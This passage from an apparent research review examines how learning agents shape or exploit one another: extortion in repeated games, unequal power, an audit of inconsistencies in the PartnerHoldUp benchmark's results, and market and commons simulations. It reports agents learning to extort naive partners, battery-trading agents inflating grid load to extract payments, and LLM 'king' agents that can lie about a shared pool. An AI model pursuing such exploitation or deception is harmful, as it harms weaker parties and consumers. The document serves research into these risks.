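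The Advantage Alignment agents also practised against earlier versions of themselves, but this practice alone does not explain the improvement. When Piche and colleagues kept it and set $\beta$ to zero, the agents did not learn to cooperate. Setting $\beta$ too high let agents increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

In their last test, which is the most relevant to a weak agent, Piche and colleagues froze six successful Advantage Alignment agents and trained new naive agents against them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most reward against a partner that retaliates. An agent that has learned to reciprocate can therefore protect itself from a naive learner without any further learning. In all three games, though, neither player has a lasting advantage, because a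 player who holds the better hand in one round may lose it in the next draw.

### Extortion and mutual extortion

Shaping can also be used to exploit other learners. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a strategy they called extortion. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) explains that the extorter ties the two players' payoffs together so that it gets most of any gain, while its partner still does best by cooperating. A naive learner faced with extortion learns to cooperate because each step towards cooperation raises its own payoff.

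The share-or-take game gives a simple example. If the strong agent fixes its rate of taking at 60 per cent, the weak agent earns 2.2 by investing and 2 by withholding, so it learns to invest, and the strong agent earns 5.2.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) show how extortion can lead to cooperation. Their method, COALA-PG, trains an agent over many successive games while its partner learns between them. The agent sees the whole history, and its update credits each action with its effect on all the partner's later games. Against naive learners, these agents learned to extort. When two extorters met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. A group of only learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection, but a group that also included naive learners reached cooperation. In the mixed group,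 the learning-aware agents stopped defecting because they could extort the naive learners, and they stopped extorting because they also played each other.

The same analysis explains why LOLA sometimes fails. LOLA agents that look only a few updates ahead learn to cooperate. When they look many updates ahead, each tries to extort the other and both do badly. Meulemans and colleagues froze a LOLA policy trained with 20 updates of look-ahead and paired it with a new naive learner, which it extorted.

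Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, get a similar result without a special shaping method. Their agents play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and remember the whole game. Half of each agent's games are against another learning agent, and half are against simple players that cooperate with a fixed, randomly drawn probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the partner's play and adapt during the game.

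Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

1. They trained an agent against the random players only. It learned to identify each partner and find a good response within one game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and their training updates then reinforced the change.

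How much an extorter gained depended on the training method. Mutual cooperation pays 1 per round in this game. An extorter trained with PPI, a method that plans with a learned model of the game, earned only about 0.9, a larger share of a smaller total. An extorter trained with A2C, an ordinary actor-critic method, earned about 1.25, which is exploitation if mutual cooperation is the fair benchmark. The third stage was also less stable with A2C, as pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back into defection.

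Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate when they had the full mix of partners. Weis and colleagues also ran two ablations, each removing one part of the set-up, and both led to mutual defection.

| Training set-up | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed partners, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Mixed partners, identity revealed at the start | Mutual defection |
| Learning partners only | Mutual defection |

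In both ablations, agents no longer had to infer who they were playing. This gave them less reason to learn to adapt during a game, and extortion works only against agents that adapt.

These results complicate the case against independent learners. The A2C agents were independent learners with local critics and private rewards, yet they learned to cooperate once they had varied partners. Giving them more information about the partner made the outcome worse. (That information went to the policy, so the result does not show that a better-informed critic would do the same.)

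### Shaping without the partner's rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, address the need for the partner's rewards. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then swaps the two roles and uses its own value function to estimate what the outcome would be worth in the partner's place:

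$$Q^C_i = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\,Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i),$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response and $\alpha$ is now the weight on the partner's side. A minus sign instead of the plus gives a second, hostile policy. The agent cooperates by default, switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps if the partner's actions cost it too much, and then returns to cooperation.

The switch is essential in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each. An agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 against a PPO learner that earned 3.7. With the switch, the pair's total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. IPPO and MAPPO had the lowest total payoffs of the methods tested, so a centralised critic did not prevent naive learners from doing poorly here. In CleanUp-Lite, agents have to clean a river before apples will grow, and the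 main difficulty is dividing that work. The purely cooperative agent did better there than the switching one.

Lee and colleagues go further and have the computer discover the update rule. Their method, DUOS, trains a rule to maximise an agent's return over its whole lifetime against learning partners. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament of five games. Lee and colleagues note that shaping can be used to exploit partners as well as to cooperate with them, and a lifetime-return objective does not rule out exploitation.

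### When only the strong agent has leverage

Mutual extortion leads to cooperation only if each agent can make the other worse off for refusing. If only the strong agent can do this, the same methods may produce stable extortion. The share-or-take game shows the possible outcomes.

| Who shapes | Strong agent's payoff | Weak agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2 |
| The strong agent, by taking 60 per cent of the time | 5.2 | 2.2 |
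| The weak agent, by withholding for two steps after each take | 4 | 4 |

When the strong agent shapes its partner, it gains 2.7 and the weak agent gains 0.2, compared with when both learn naively. This is exploitation when measured against the fair benchmark of 4 each, but a study that reported only the total payoff would count it as a success because both agents are better off. The weak agent can do much better by shaping the strong one, if it remembers how it was treated and the strong agent is reasonably patient (with a discount factor above about 0.62). But like an exit threat, this works only while the strong agent cannot easily replace its partner.

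The experiments on one-sided shaping fit the second row of the table. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that every shaping method it tested against naive learners in repeated matrix games produced extortion-like policies. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found the same kind of exploitation between language models, and in two of its three games the partners that started out more cooperative ended up worse off. In these studies, and in those of Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues, the advantage comes from how an agent learns, and the games give neither side structural power. The studies show that a better learner can extort a naive one, but they do not show what happens when both can shape and the rules favour one of them.

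Morri and colleagues come closest to testing that. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, a partner's defection takes 3 points from one agent and 11 from the other, so the agents have very different power to hurt each other. Pairs using the new method still reached the highest total payoff. But both agents used the cooperative policy, so neither was trying to exploit the other, and the published curves show only the total payoff. The method also assumes that both agents have the same actions and face the same kind of game. If a strong agent imagines itself in the weak agent's place but assumes it would still have its own resources and alternatives, it will underestimate the harm it does.

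The most direct evidence on unequal leverage comes from studies of people. When players have equal power, extortion tends to fail. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that extorters outscored each opponent but earned less than generous players, because people gave up some of their own payoff to punish the extorters.

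In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that players were more likely to extort their partners when they could replace them. One player in each group played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of two others. In some groups, that central player could also swap one partner for a waiting substitute every ten rounds. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 became extorters, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extorters cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent and earned 16.1 cents. Where the central player had the same power but did not extort, both sides averaged 22.1 cents, 5 less than the extorters earned and 6 more than their partners did. The few partners who resisted extortion were usually replaced.

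Replacement power did not harm partners on average, because the 16 of the 29 central players who chose not to extort their partners also got more cooperation from them. People may hold back because they care about fairness, but an agent trained only on its own return has no such reason. If extortion increases that return, a strong agent that understands its partner's learning will be better at extortion than a naive one.

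## Does the hold-up benchmark show what it is said to show?

The game described in the PartnerHoldUp-v0 documentation could not have produced the results table given there. Anyone can check this using the payoff formulas, trust rule and exit rule in the same documentation. A later study gives some support for the claim that MAPPO earns more than IPPO in games of this type, but it does not show how the two agents divide the gains.

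### Returns that are too small

In Coopetition-Gym's evaluation protocol, a return is the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. At each step, a weak agent keeps its endowment of 80 if it contributes nothing, earns at least 88 from its own production if it contributes everything, and receives more than 80 if it contributes any amount in between. A full episode of 100 steps is therefore worth at least 8,000 to the weak agent, yet its highest return in the table is 64.2. The strong agent earns at least 95.9 per step, but three of its six returns are lower than that.

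The returns cannot be averages per step either, because every weak return is below the minimum for one step. The documentation says that trust affects payoffs, but in the symmetric version of the game it only increases them.

Perhaps someone divided all the returns by a common factor and did not record it. This would leave the agents' shares unchanged, but one of the shares is also impossible. The weak agent does worst relative to the strong one when it contributes nothing and the strong agent contributes 19, which pays them 80 and 160.9. It therefore always gets at least 33.2 per cent of the total. In the table, it gets 26.1 per cent when the strong agent follows a fixed exploitative policy. (Trust could explain this if it scaled the two agents' payoffs by different amounts.)

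The returns don't look like training rewards either. The weak agent's integrated reward includes 85 per cent of the strong agent's payoff, so under the payoff formulas it is at least 14 per cent higher than the strong agent's integrated reward at every step. But the strong agent has the higher return in all six rows of the table.

The payoffs documented for the equilibrium also disagree with the formulas, so the mismatch is not a single misprint. Coopetition-Gym lists payoffs of about 95 and 68 when the strong agent contributes 45 and the weak agent 30, but the formulas give 152 and 119 even without any joint value. For the symmetric game, it lists 72.3 for each agent at contributions of 35, where the formula gives at least 136.7.

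The results table and the documented equilibrium seem to use the same scale, which makes MAPPO's result less impressive. Its returns of 98.2 and 64.2 are close to the 95 and 68 that the documentation assigns to "mutual low cooperation", and the totals are almost identical. The documentation lists 125 and 92 for a moderately cooperative pair. Measured against the low-cooperation payoffs, MAPPO's strong agent is 3.2 points above and its weak agent 3.8 points below, which is still exploitation. IPPO's strong agent is 7.6 points above and its weak agent 15.6 below. The earlier finding that MAPPO eliminates exploitation depends on using the "fair" constant policy as the benchmark.

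### An exploitation rate that rises with generosity

The exploitation rate in the table's last column is the strong agent's contribution rate minus the weak agent's. According to the documentation, a higher value means more exploitation, but the value rises when the strong agent contributes more.

A reversed sign does not fully explain the problem, because the table gives a rate of 0.52 for random play. When both agents play randomly, each contributes half its endowment on average, so the rate should be close to 0 whichever fraction is subtracted from the other.

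The exploitative strong agent has a rate of 0.68 in the table, which by the formula means that it contributes at least 68 per cent of its endowment and its partner at most 32 per cent. That is far above the strong agent's 35 per cent baseline, and a partner treated this well at every step would come to trust it almost completely. The pair's average trust would then be at least about 0.5, but the table gives it as 0.22.

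Coopetition-Gym's evaluation protocol gives a different definition, "instances of unilateral defection", but that does not fit the column either. A constant policy does the same thing at every step, so its rate would have to be 0 or 1, yet the table lists 0.35 for the fair constant policy. The values for random and constant play look more like average contribution rates, but then the exploitative strong agent would belong to the most generous pair in the table. No documented definition fits the column, so its values are not evidence for or against either training method.

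### How much there is to gain

The game's documentation doesn't define the joint value $G$ that the agents divide 60 to 40. Three definitions are plausible. The first, used in the earlier calculations, is 0.60 times the geometric mean of the contributions, as Pant and Yu's general model implies. The second is the geometric mean alone. The third is the geometric mean multiplied by a bonus that grows with the lower of the two contribution rates, as in Coopetition-Gym's symmetric game.

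The choice affects the one-shot equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its contribution alone, ignoring trust and exit. For the first two versions, write $G = k\sqrt{a_S a_W}$, with $k$ equal to 0.60 or 1. Contributing one more unit costs an agent 1, and at the equilibrium this equals what the unit brings back. Under private reward,

$$\frac{20}{1+a_S} + 0.30\,k\sqrt{\frac{a_W}{a_S}} = 1, \qquad \frac{20}{1+a_W} + 0.20\,k\sqrt{\frac{a_S}{a_W}} = 1.$$

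Under integrated reward, each agent also counts part of its partner's share of the joint value, so 0.30 becomes 0.37 and 0.20 becomes 0.455. Each pair in the table lists the strong agent first.

| Joint value | Payoffs at contributions of 45 and 30 | Equilibrium contributions, private reward | Equilibrium contributions, integrated reward | Highest possible total payoff compared with the private equilibrium |
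|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 × geometric mean | 165, 127 | 23, 22 | 25, 26 | 0.2% higher |
| Geometric mean | 174, 133 | 27, 24 | 32, 34 | 1% higher |
| Geometric mean with bonus | 179, 137 | 32, 26 | 55, 50 | 9% higher |

No row contains the documented equilibrium of 45 and 30. According to the documentation, the total payoff is 58 per cent higher under full cooperation than at equilibrium. But with the first two versions of the joint value, both agents would be worse off if they contributed fully than if they contributed 45 and 30.

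Under these formulas, the strong agent has little to gain by exploiting its partner. In the first version, when both agents contribute their baselines of 42 and 28, the strong agent earns 165.6 and the weak agent 127.6. The strong agent's best one-step deviation is to cut its contribution to about 24, which raises its payoff to 169.7 and lowers the weak agent's to 125.5. Contributing nothing would reduce the strong agent's payoff to 120.

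The strong agent's incentive to exploit the weak agent is larger when the pair starts from higher contributions. Pant and Yu's audit test halves one agent's contribution. In this test, the strong agent would gain at the weak agent's expense from starting levels of 40, 60 and 80 per cent, but would lose from 20 per cent. The game therefore contains an incentive to exploit, which is the same for IPPO and MAPPO.

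The symmetric game multiplies the payoff by 1 plus a sensitivity constant times the level of trust. If the hold-up game did the same with its own constant of 1.2, full trust would multiply payoffs by 2.2, and preserving trust would matter far more than a gain of 4 points.

### Dependence or devotion

With the plain geometric mean, switching from private to integrated reward raises the weak agent's equilibrium contribution from 24 to 34 and the strong agent's from 27 to 32. The weak agent then gives 43 per cent of its endowment and the strong agent 26 per cent. The switch raises the strong agent's payoff by about 2.9 and lowers the weak agent's by about 0.5. Measured against the private equilibrium, the reward design alone has produced a small amount of exploitation.

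Whether this is realistic depends on what the dependence weight of 0.85 represents. Coopetition-Gym describes it as "instrumental concern" rather than altruism, because a firm that relies on a partner needs that partner to succeed. A supplier with one customer does have reason to care whether that customer stays in business.

But the payoff formulas already include some of this dependence. If the strong agent contributes less, joint value falls and the weak agent loses part of its share. The integrated reward then adds 85 per cent of the strong agent's entire payoff, including the endowment it kept.

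This can reverse the weak agent's training signal. In the earlier example, the strong agent gained 11.3 from a cut from 60 to 30, and the weak agent lost 3.4. But the integrated reward used to train the weak agent rises by $0.85 \times 11.3 - 3.4 = 6.2$ when the strong agent short-changes it in this way.

A real supplier might benefit in this way if it owned shares in its customer, but that income would belong in its payoff. If it needs a healthy customer because it wants future orders, the model could make those orders depend on the customer's success. As written, the reward makes the weak agent value the strong agent's profit for its own sake, which resembles altruism more than dependence. Private rewards would allow a cleaner test of whether the training method causes exploitation, with the agents' dependence represented only in the payoffs and the exit rule.

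### How soon the weak agent leaves

A strong agent that contributes nothing ends the relationship at step three, no sooner than the one that contributed 30 in the earlier example. Even from full trust, three clear violations in a row would reduce trust to 0.09 and end the relationship. Under random play, the strong agent falls below its baseline about 35 per cent of the time, so at most about one episode in twenty would reach step 100.

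These figures use Pant and Yu's general trust rule, in which almost any shortfall counts as a full violation. In the symmetric game, Coopetition-Gym instead scales the signal to the size of the shortfall. With this scaled rule and the hold-up game's settings, contributing nothing ends the relationship at step two, but contributing 30 instead of the baseline 42 takes nine steps to end it.

Under the general trust rule, a strong agent can also avoid exit by contributing nothing at every second step and clearly more than its baseline at the others. The weak agent's trust then settles into a cycle between 0.25 and 0.11, just above the exit threshold of 0.10, and the relationship lasts the full 100 steps.

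Reputation damage may rule this out. In the symmetric game, each clear violation adds a fixed amount to the damage score, and trust cannot exceed 1 minus that score. Under this rule, with the hold-up game's settings, a second violation within 17 steps of the first would end the relationship. The exit threat could therefore be weak or strict, depending on a rule the game's documentation does not fully specify.

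The exit rule also makes the result for the fixed exploitative policy, the most exploitative in the table, hard to explain. This policy gives the strong agent its highest return, 108.3, with an average final trust of only 0.22. A strong agent that always contributed clearly less than its baseline would soon lose the relationship and all later rewards. If it always contributed clearly more, the weak agent's trust would approach 1. A policy that mixed the two might produce both figures, but the documentation does not describe one.

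Episode length would show whether relationships ended early. It is one of the evaluation protocol's core measures, but the results table leaves it out.

### Same information, different code

*Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the documentation of CleanMARL, a library of training algorithms, gives the critic's input as the only difference between MAPPO and IPPO. That difference disappears in the hold-up game because both agents observe the full state.

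If MAPPO's critic is exact, giving it the other agent's current action as an additional input would change only the noise in the gradient estimate, by the policy gradient theorem. If the two methods really produced different behaviour here, the cause was probably something else.

The code is one possible explanation. Coopetition-Gym's sample code for IPPO creates a single PPO model in Stable-Baselines3 and connects it to the whole game, so the model would choose both agents' contributions. The game returns two rewards, but a standard PPO model learns from one, and the sample does not show how to combine them. If the IPPO row came from this code, the "independent learners" were a single controller, which is more centralised than MAPPO. The protocol lists MAPPO as an optional baseline but provides no code for it.

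In the 2026 study, IPPO's agents are independent by definition, but Pant and Yu used different software for the two methods, training IPPO through Stable-Baselines3 and MAPPO through their own package. They kept each algorithm's settings fixed across games and matched the defaults of the original papers where possible. This prevents tuning for a particular game but does not guarantee that IPPO and MAPPO had the same settings.

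Training settings could affect the results in this game. Coopetition-Gym recommends an entropy coefficient of 0.02, which encourages more varied actions, because this "helps explore fair strategies", but the evaluation protocol's example uses 0.01. The documentation doesn't list the coefficient or training length used for either method.

Shared networks or pooled rewards could also have caused the result. Coopetition-Gym attributes MAPPO's faster learning in the symmetric game to a "shared critic". If the MAPPO agents in the hold-up game shared a critic with one output, or trained on a pooled reward, the comparison varied more than the information given to the critic.

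### What the 2026 study adds

Pant and Yu's technical report of May 2026 matches the documentation on the number of agents, the 100-step limit and the weak agent's dependence weight of 0.85, but not on trust. It places the game in a group with "no evolving relational state" and says that trust does not build up over an episode. If that were true, a critic would have no delayed loss of trust to predict, and the main argument for a centralised critic would not apply to this game.

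Other passages in the same report suggest that the game does include trust. According to them, exploitation damages the relationship for the rest of the episode, the code shared by the environments combines the payoff and trust models, and "trust collapse" occurs in this game.

That third passage contains the report's only result for the hold-up game under different rewards. With MADDPG, which gives each agent a centralised critic, trust collapsed in about one of seven training runs with integrated reward and about two of seven with private reward. A difference of one run is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, but the collapses show that a centralised critic does not reliably preserve the relationship. MASAC, which also uses centralised critics, sometimes produced undefined values during training on this game.

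The report does not print full rankings for each game, but its appendix on rankings gives a command for generating them from the released data. The closest printed figures for IPPO and MAPPO are averages over the hold-up game and four others, under integrated reward.

| Method | Mean return over the five games |
|---|---|
| QMIX | 68,427 |
| ISAC | 65,364 |
| MAPPO | 37,480 |
| Random play | 17,595 |
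| IPPO | 13,489 |

These returns are at least the right size, since contributions of 45 and 30 over a full hold-up episode would give the two agents a combined payoff of about 29,000.

MAPPO's average is 2.8 times IPPO's, but IPPO scored lower than random play, which suggests that it learned little. ISAC, another independent learner with a different learning rule, scored far higher than MAPPO. The gap between ISAC and IPPO is about twice the gap between MAPPO and IPPO, so independence alone cannot explain IPPO's poor result.

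Pant and Yu also compare the best centralised method with the best independent one. The centralised method did better in all five games, including the hold-up game, by an average of 4.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 6.7). The best centralised method was QMIX, which learns a team value, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic's information. The paper does not report separate returns for the strong and weak agents.

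Pant and Yu also compare each of IPPO and MAPPO under different rewards across the whole suite. For each method, they calculate how much higher its return is with integrated reward than with private reward, as a share of the integrated return. The median is below 20 per cent for both methods, and they conclude that the policies are largely insensitive to the reward. But integrated returns are higher partly because they count some payoffs twice. In the hold-up game, agents that always contributed 45 and 30 under both rewards would show a difference of about 39 per cent. If Pant and Yu measured each return using the reward the agents were trained on, a low figure does not show that behaviour stayed the same.

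### The best defence of the reported gap

A defender could accept that the documentation is unreliable but maintain that the experiment was real. The returns may have been rescaled, the payoffs may include an effect of trust that the formulas omit, and the exploitation column may be mislabelled. None of these errors would necessarily change which method treated the weak agent better. The 2026 averages, which come from different training runs, also put MAPPO ahead of IPPO.

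Two critics with the same information can still differ in accuracy, for example because one learns from both agents' experience. In the hold-up game, a small difference in accuracy could have a large effect. At baseline contributions, the strong agent can gain only about 4 points from a one-step cut, but it loses more than 160 points for every step it misses after the weak agent leaves. A method that learned about the exit rule slightly sooner could therefore behave much better.

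This mechanism doesn't match the table. If IPPO's relationships ended early, both agents should have earned less than under MAPPO, but the strong agent earned 4.4 points more. IPPO's strong agent may instead have exploited its partner repeatedly without driving it away, which some versions of the trust rule allow. But under the payoff formulas, the best one-step cut from the baseline gains the strong agent about twice what the weak agent loses, whereas in the table the weak agent loses 2.7 points for each point the strong agent gains. The weak agent's reaction might explain the difference, but this can't be checked without the agents' contributions.

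The differences could also be due to chance. The table gives no measure of spread, but for the symmetric game Coopetition-Gym gives standard deviations of 11.3 for IPPO and 9.2 for MAPPO. If these measure variation between training runs, and the hold-up game varies by a similar amount, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 6.5. The hold-up totals differ by 7.4, which could easily be chance. The gap of 11.8 in the weak agent's returns might be more reliable, but their spread is unpublished.

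Rerunning the comparison would take little compute. Coopetition-Gym estimates that a million training steps on the hold-up game take about 50 minutes on a modest graphics card, so five runs of each method would take a little over eight hours.

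## Do independent learners drift toward exploitation in other settings?

If independent learning itself pushes strong agents towards exploitation, the same drift should appear outside the hold-up game. Researchers have trained independent learners in several other games where some agents can exclude, outbid or command others. A final outcome counts as drift only if it is worse for the weak side than both the outcome at the start of training and a fair benchmark. The first comparison is needed because untrained networks act almost at random, and in some markets random behaviour already looks like exploitation.

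### Shutting others out of a shared resource

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example. Twelve independent deep Q-learners with private rewards play an apple-gathering game much like *Harvest*. A patch stripped bare does not regrow, and agents can use a beam to remove each other for 25 steps. The study has no centralised comparison.

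For about 900 episodes, the agents learned to gather apples faster and stopped using the beam. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to remove each other, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

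Perolat and colleagues then created unequal power by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a small territory, where it kept the apples growing and earned more than the others. The other eleven usually stripped the rest of the map of apples.

The eleven unarmed agents might have done no better without the armed one, so what looks like exploitation may not be. When no agent had a beam, they also often ran out of apples before the episode ended. Perolat and colleagues estimated average returns for different mixes of tagging policies (which use the beam) and non-tagging policies. Late in training, when there were more than five non-taggers, switching one to tagging raised the returns of the remaining non-taggers and lowered those of the existing taggers. A tagging policy always earned more than a non-tagging one, so every agent had a reason to tag, although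 the group did best with seven non-taggers.

In another experiment, all the agents had beams, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. With more entrances, or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

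All the agents in that experiment had the same abilities, so the early leader had no structural power as defined here. The walls let it keep an advantage it had gained by learning first. A strong agent that learns faster than its weak partner could gain a similar lead before the partner learns to respond.

### Dominance between equals

Independent policy-gradient learners can also end up in unequal relationships even when they start with equal power. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six PPO agents to play Chicken in random pairs. Each player chooses hawk or dove. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Each agent had its own network and observed only which opponent it faced.

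The groups settled into stable hierarchies, in which the dominant agent of a pair usually played hawk and the other dove. If the fair benchmark is two doves, the dominant agent gains 5 and its partner loses 2, which is exploitation. If they took turns playing hawk, each would earn 1.5 on average.

Which agent became dominant appeared to be arbitrary. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and no hierarchy appeared more than three times. An experiment with a strong and a weak agent therefore needs both a control in which the agents have equal power and enough training runs to separate the effect of power from chance.

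Rachum and colleagues did not test a centralised critic, but the payoffs suggest that an exact one would not stop the subordinate agent from being exploited. Against a partner that always plays hawk, dove earns −2 and hawk earns −10, so a centralised critic and an independent one would both teach the agent to keep playing dove.

### Generators that could raise prices

Electricity markets give sellers a different kind of power, because buyers need electricity and often cannot reduce their demand at short notice. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five such markets. It trains each learner on its own profit with IPPO or SAC, another actor-critic method, each with and without parameter sharing. None of the learners has a centralised critic. The buyers in the three markets for generators do not learn, so exploitation here means sellers profit by charging buyers more than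 they would pay if every seller bid its true cost.

In the day-ahead market, generators bid for each hour of the following day. In a model of the British grid with 66 generators, both versions of IPPO ended with bids averaging about 1.5 times cost. Prices were 50 per cent above the level under truthful bidding with parameter sharing, and 56 per cent above without it. Production costs changed by less than 1 per cent, so almost all the increase was a transfer from buyers to generators.

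The result counts as exploitation by this benchmark, but there is little sign of drift. Untrained networks bid near the middle of the permitted range of 1 to 2 times cost, so the learners finished roughly where they had started. On two other grids, profits fell during training because the generators that set the price learned to bid closer to cost, though final prices were still 7 to 29 per cent above the truthful level. On one of these grids, bids could range from 1 to 1.4 times cost, and the average bid ended at about 1.2, again the middle of the range.

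Training did not remove the high British prices because no generator could gain by changing its own bid alone. When Pan and colleagues varied one generator's bid and held the others at their learned levels, its profit was highest when it bid about 1.5 to 1.7 times its cost, and no bid earned it more than it was already earning. The generators could have earned more by raising their bids together, but they did not learn to do so.

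The balancing market corrects small differences between the day-ahead schedule and actual demand. In this market, training clearly moved bids towards cost. The 30 generators scheduled to run started with average bids between 1.48 and 1.61 times cost.

| Training method | Average bid after training, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| IPPO with parameter sharing | 1.04 |
| IPPO without parameter sharing | 1.24 |
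| SAC with parameter sharing | 1.40 |
| SAC without parameter sharing | 1.39 |

Pan and colleagues explain the fall by arguing that a generator that raises its bid alone loses output to its competitors. They tested this by raising the bid of each of the 30 generators separately while the others bid truthfully. The truthful bid was the most profitable for 19 generators. When bidding twice their cost, 27 lost money, in the worst case \$8 million a day. Each independent learner could detect this loss from its own profit, without information about its competitors.

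Parameter sharing explains much of the difference between the two IPPO results. Another 36 generators never ran, so their bids had no effect on their profits. Without sharing, their average bid barely changed, from 1.48 to 1.49. With sharing, it fell from 1.52 to 1.03, because the common network learned from the generators that did run. Sharing a network can therefore make agents look more restrained even if they have learned nothing from their own experience. The hold-up benchmark does not document whether its MAPPO agents shared networks, so its results call for caution.

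The fall in bids is established for only one grid. For a second grid, Pan and colleagues report returns, which rose slowly under IPPO, but not bids. Bids are also an imperfect measure of harm in this market, because total profit barely changed when all 66 generators raised their bids by the same proportion.

### When profitable behaviour goes unfound

The reserve market pays generators to keep spare capacity available. If all 66 generators raised their reserve bids to £150 per megawatt-hour, their combined profit would rise by £9.05 million a day. A generator that raised its bid alone would typically gain nothing, and none of the learners found the joint increase. Untrained networks earned £2 million to £4.5 million a day more than truthful bidders, but IPPO with parameter sharing lost most of this advantage during training and ended £0.56 million ahead.

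As in the Climb Game, a centralised critic that predicted each generator's own profit would probably not help these generators find the better joint outcome. Training them on their combined profit would directly reward them for increasing it. A team reward could therefore hurt buyers, who are outside the team, even though it protects a weak agent within it.

Independent learners discovered a profitable manipulation in a local flexibility market, where the grid operator pays companies with batteries to relieve an overloaded power line. The learners kept their prices near the minimum because a small increase lost them business, although a company could have earned more by charging about 3.2 times the minimum. Instead, they learned to plan battery charging that put more load on the line, so the operator had to buy more relief. With 24 companies trained by SAC with parameter sharing, the share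 of hours in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent as learners replaced non-learning companies. Most of the effect disappeared when the operator's calculation excluded the extra charging.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of repeated pricing games, independent learners reached prices above the competitive level using only their own payoff histories. Most of those studies had two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. High prices can also depend on how similar the learners are. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that Q-learning sellers had difficulty reaching high profits for everyone once their training settings differed.

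### A carbon-price study with both IPPO and MAPPO

The electricity study by Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues compares IPPO and MAPPO among sixteen generating companies with unequal market positions. Eight start with power plants, and eight are new entrants. Each company trains on its own profit under both methods, so the reward does not differ between them.

Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues studied a proposed Italian policy that would remove the carbon price from the bids of certain gas plants and recover the cost through consumers' bills. In the main IPPO experiments, the policy cut total costs by 8.8 per cent and raised emissions by 24.6 per cent in the configuration used to compare IPPO with MAPPO. They repeated the comparison with three training runs per method. Total costs and emissions were largely the same under both, although IPPO led to more solar power and MAPPO to more offshore wind.

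The training method therefore made little difference to the effects of the government's intervention. But this does not show whether MAPPO would restrain an agent that learns to manipulate others, because the government's removal of the carbon price is a fixed rule in each scenario. Generators must also bid at cost, so they cannot learn to raise their bids, though they can affect prices by investing less.

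Early in training, the companies built too much and lost money, while consumers had lower costs. The companies then learned to cut investment until they earned steady profits, whereas perfect competition would have pushed profits close to zero. Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute the profits partly to the small number of companies and to implicit coordination over repeated training, and partly to the option of not investing, which earned zero without risk. The companies' rewards followed similar trends under IPPO and MAPPO, so if this counts as a drift at consumers' expense, MAPPO's centralised critic did not prevent it.

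The settings also meant that the critics could make little difference. The study used $\gamma = 1$ within PPO and $\lambda = 0.995$, with six steps per simulated year. If a critic failed to predict a loss ten years after an investment, the loss would still count towards that investment's advantage at 74 per cent of its size. With the hold-up benchmark's sample settings, a loss after the same number of steps would count at less than 3 per cent, so a more accurate critic could matter much more.

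In the cooperative redistribution task of *CoRe-MARL* (2026), MAPPO gave the worst-served centre 31.0 per cent more service than IPPO did. It also raised total service by 11.4 per cent, which suggests that the agents coordinated better. A fairer outcome under MAPPO therefore does not necessarily mean that a strong agent held back.

### Language models as bosses and kings

Experiments with language models can show how agents use power given to them. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model share a pool of \$120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a limit of \$120. If less than \$12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

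Three of the games give one agent more power than the others. In one, a "boss" moves last and sees what the other agents took, but has the same limit of \$30 per round as they do. In another, a "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and can lie.

The figures below are averages calculated from Borah's results for six models, with five runs per model in each game. Over-use is the proportion of turns in which an agent took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount.

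| Game | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Over-use by ordinary agents | Over-use by the dominant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 90% | 9% | none present |
| Boss | 47% | 35% | 60% |
| King | 23% | 47% | 72% |
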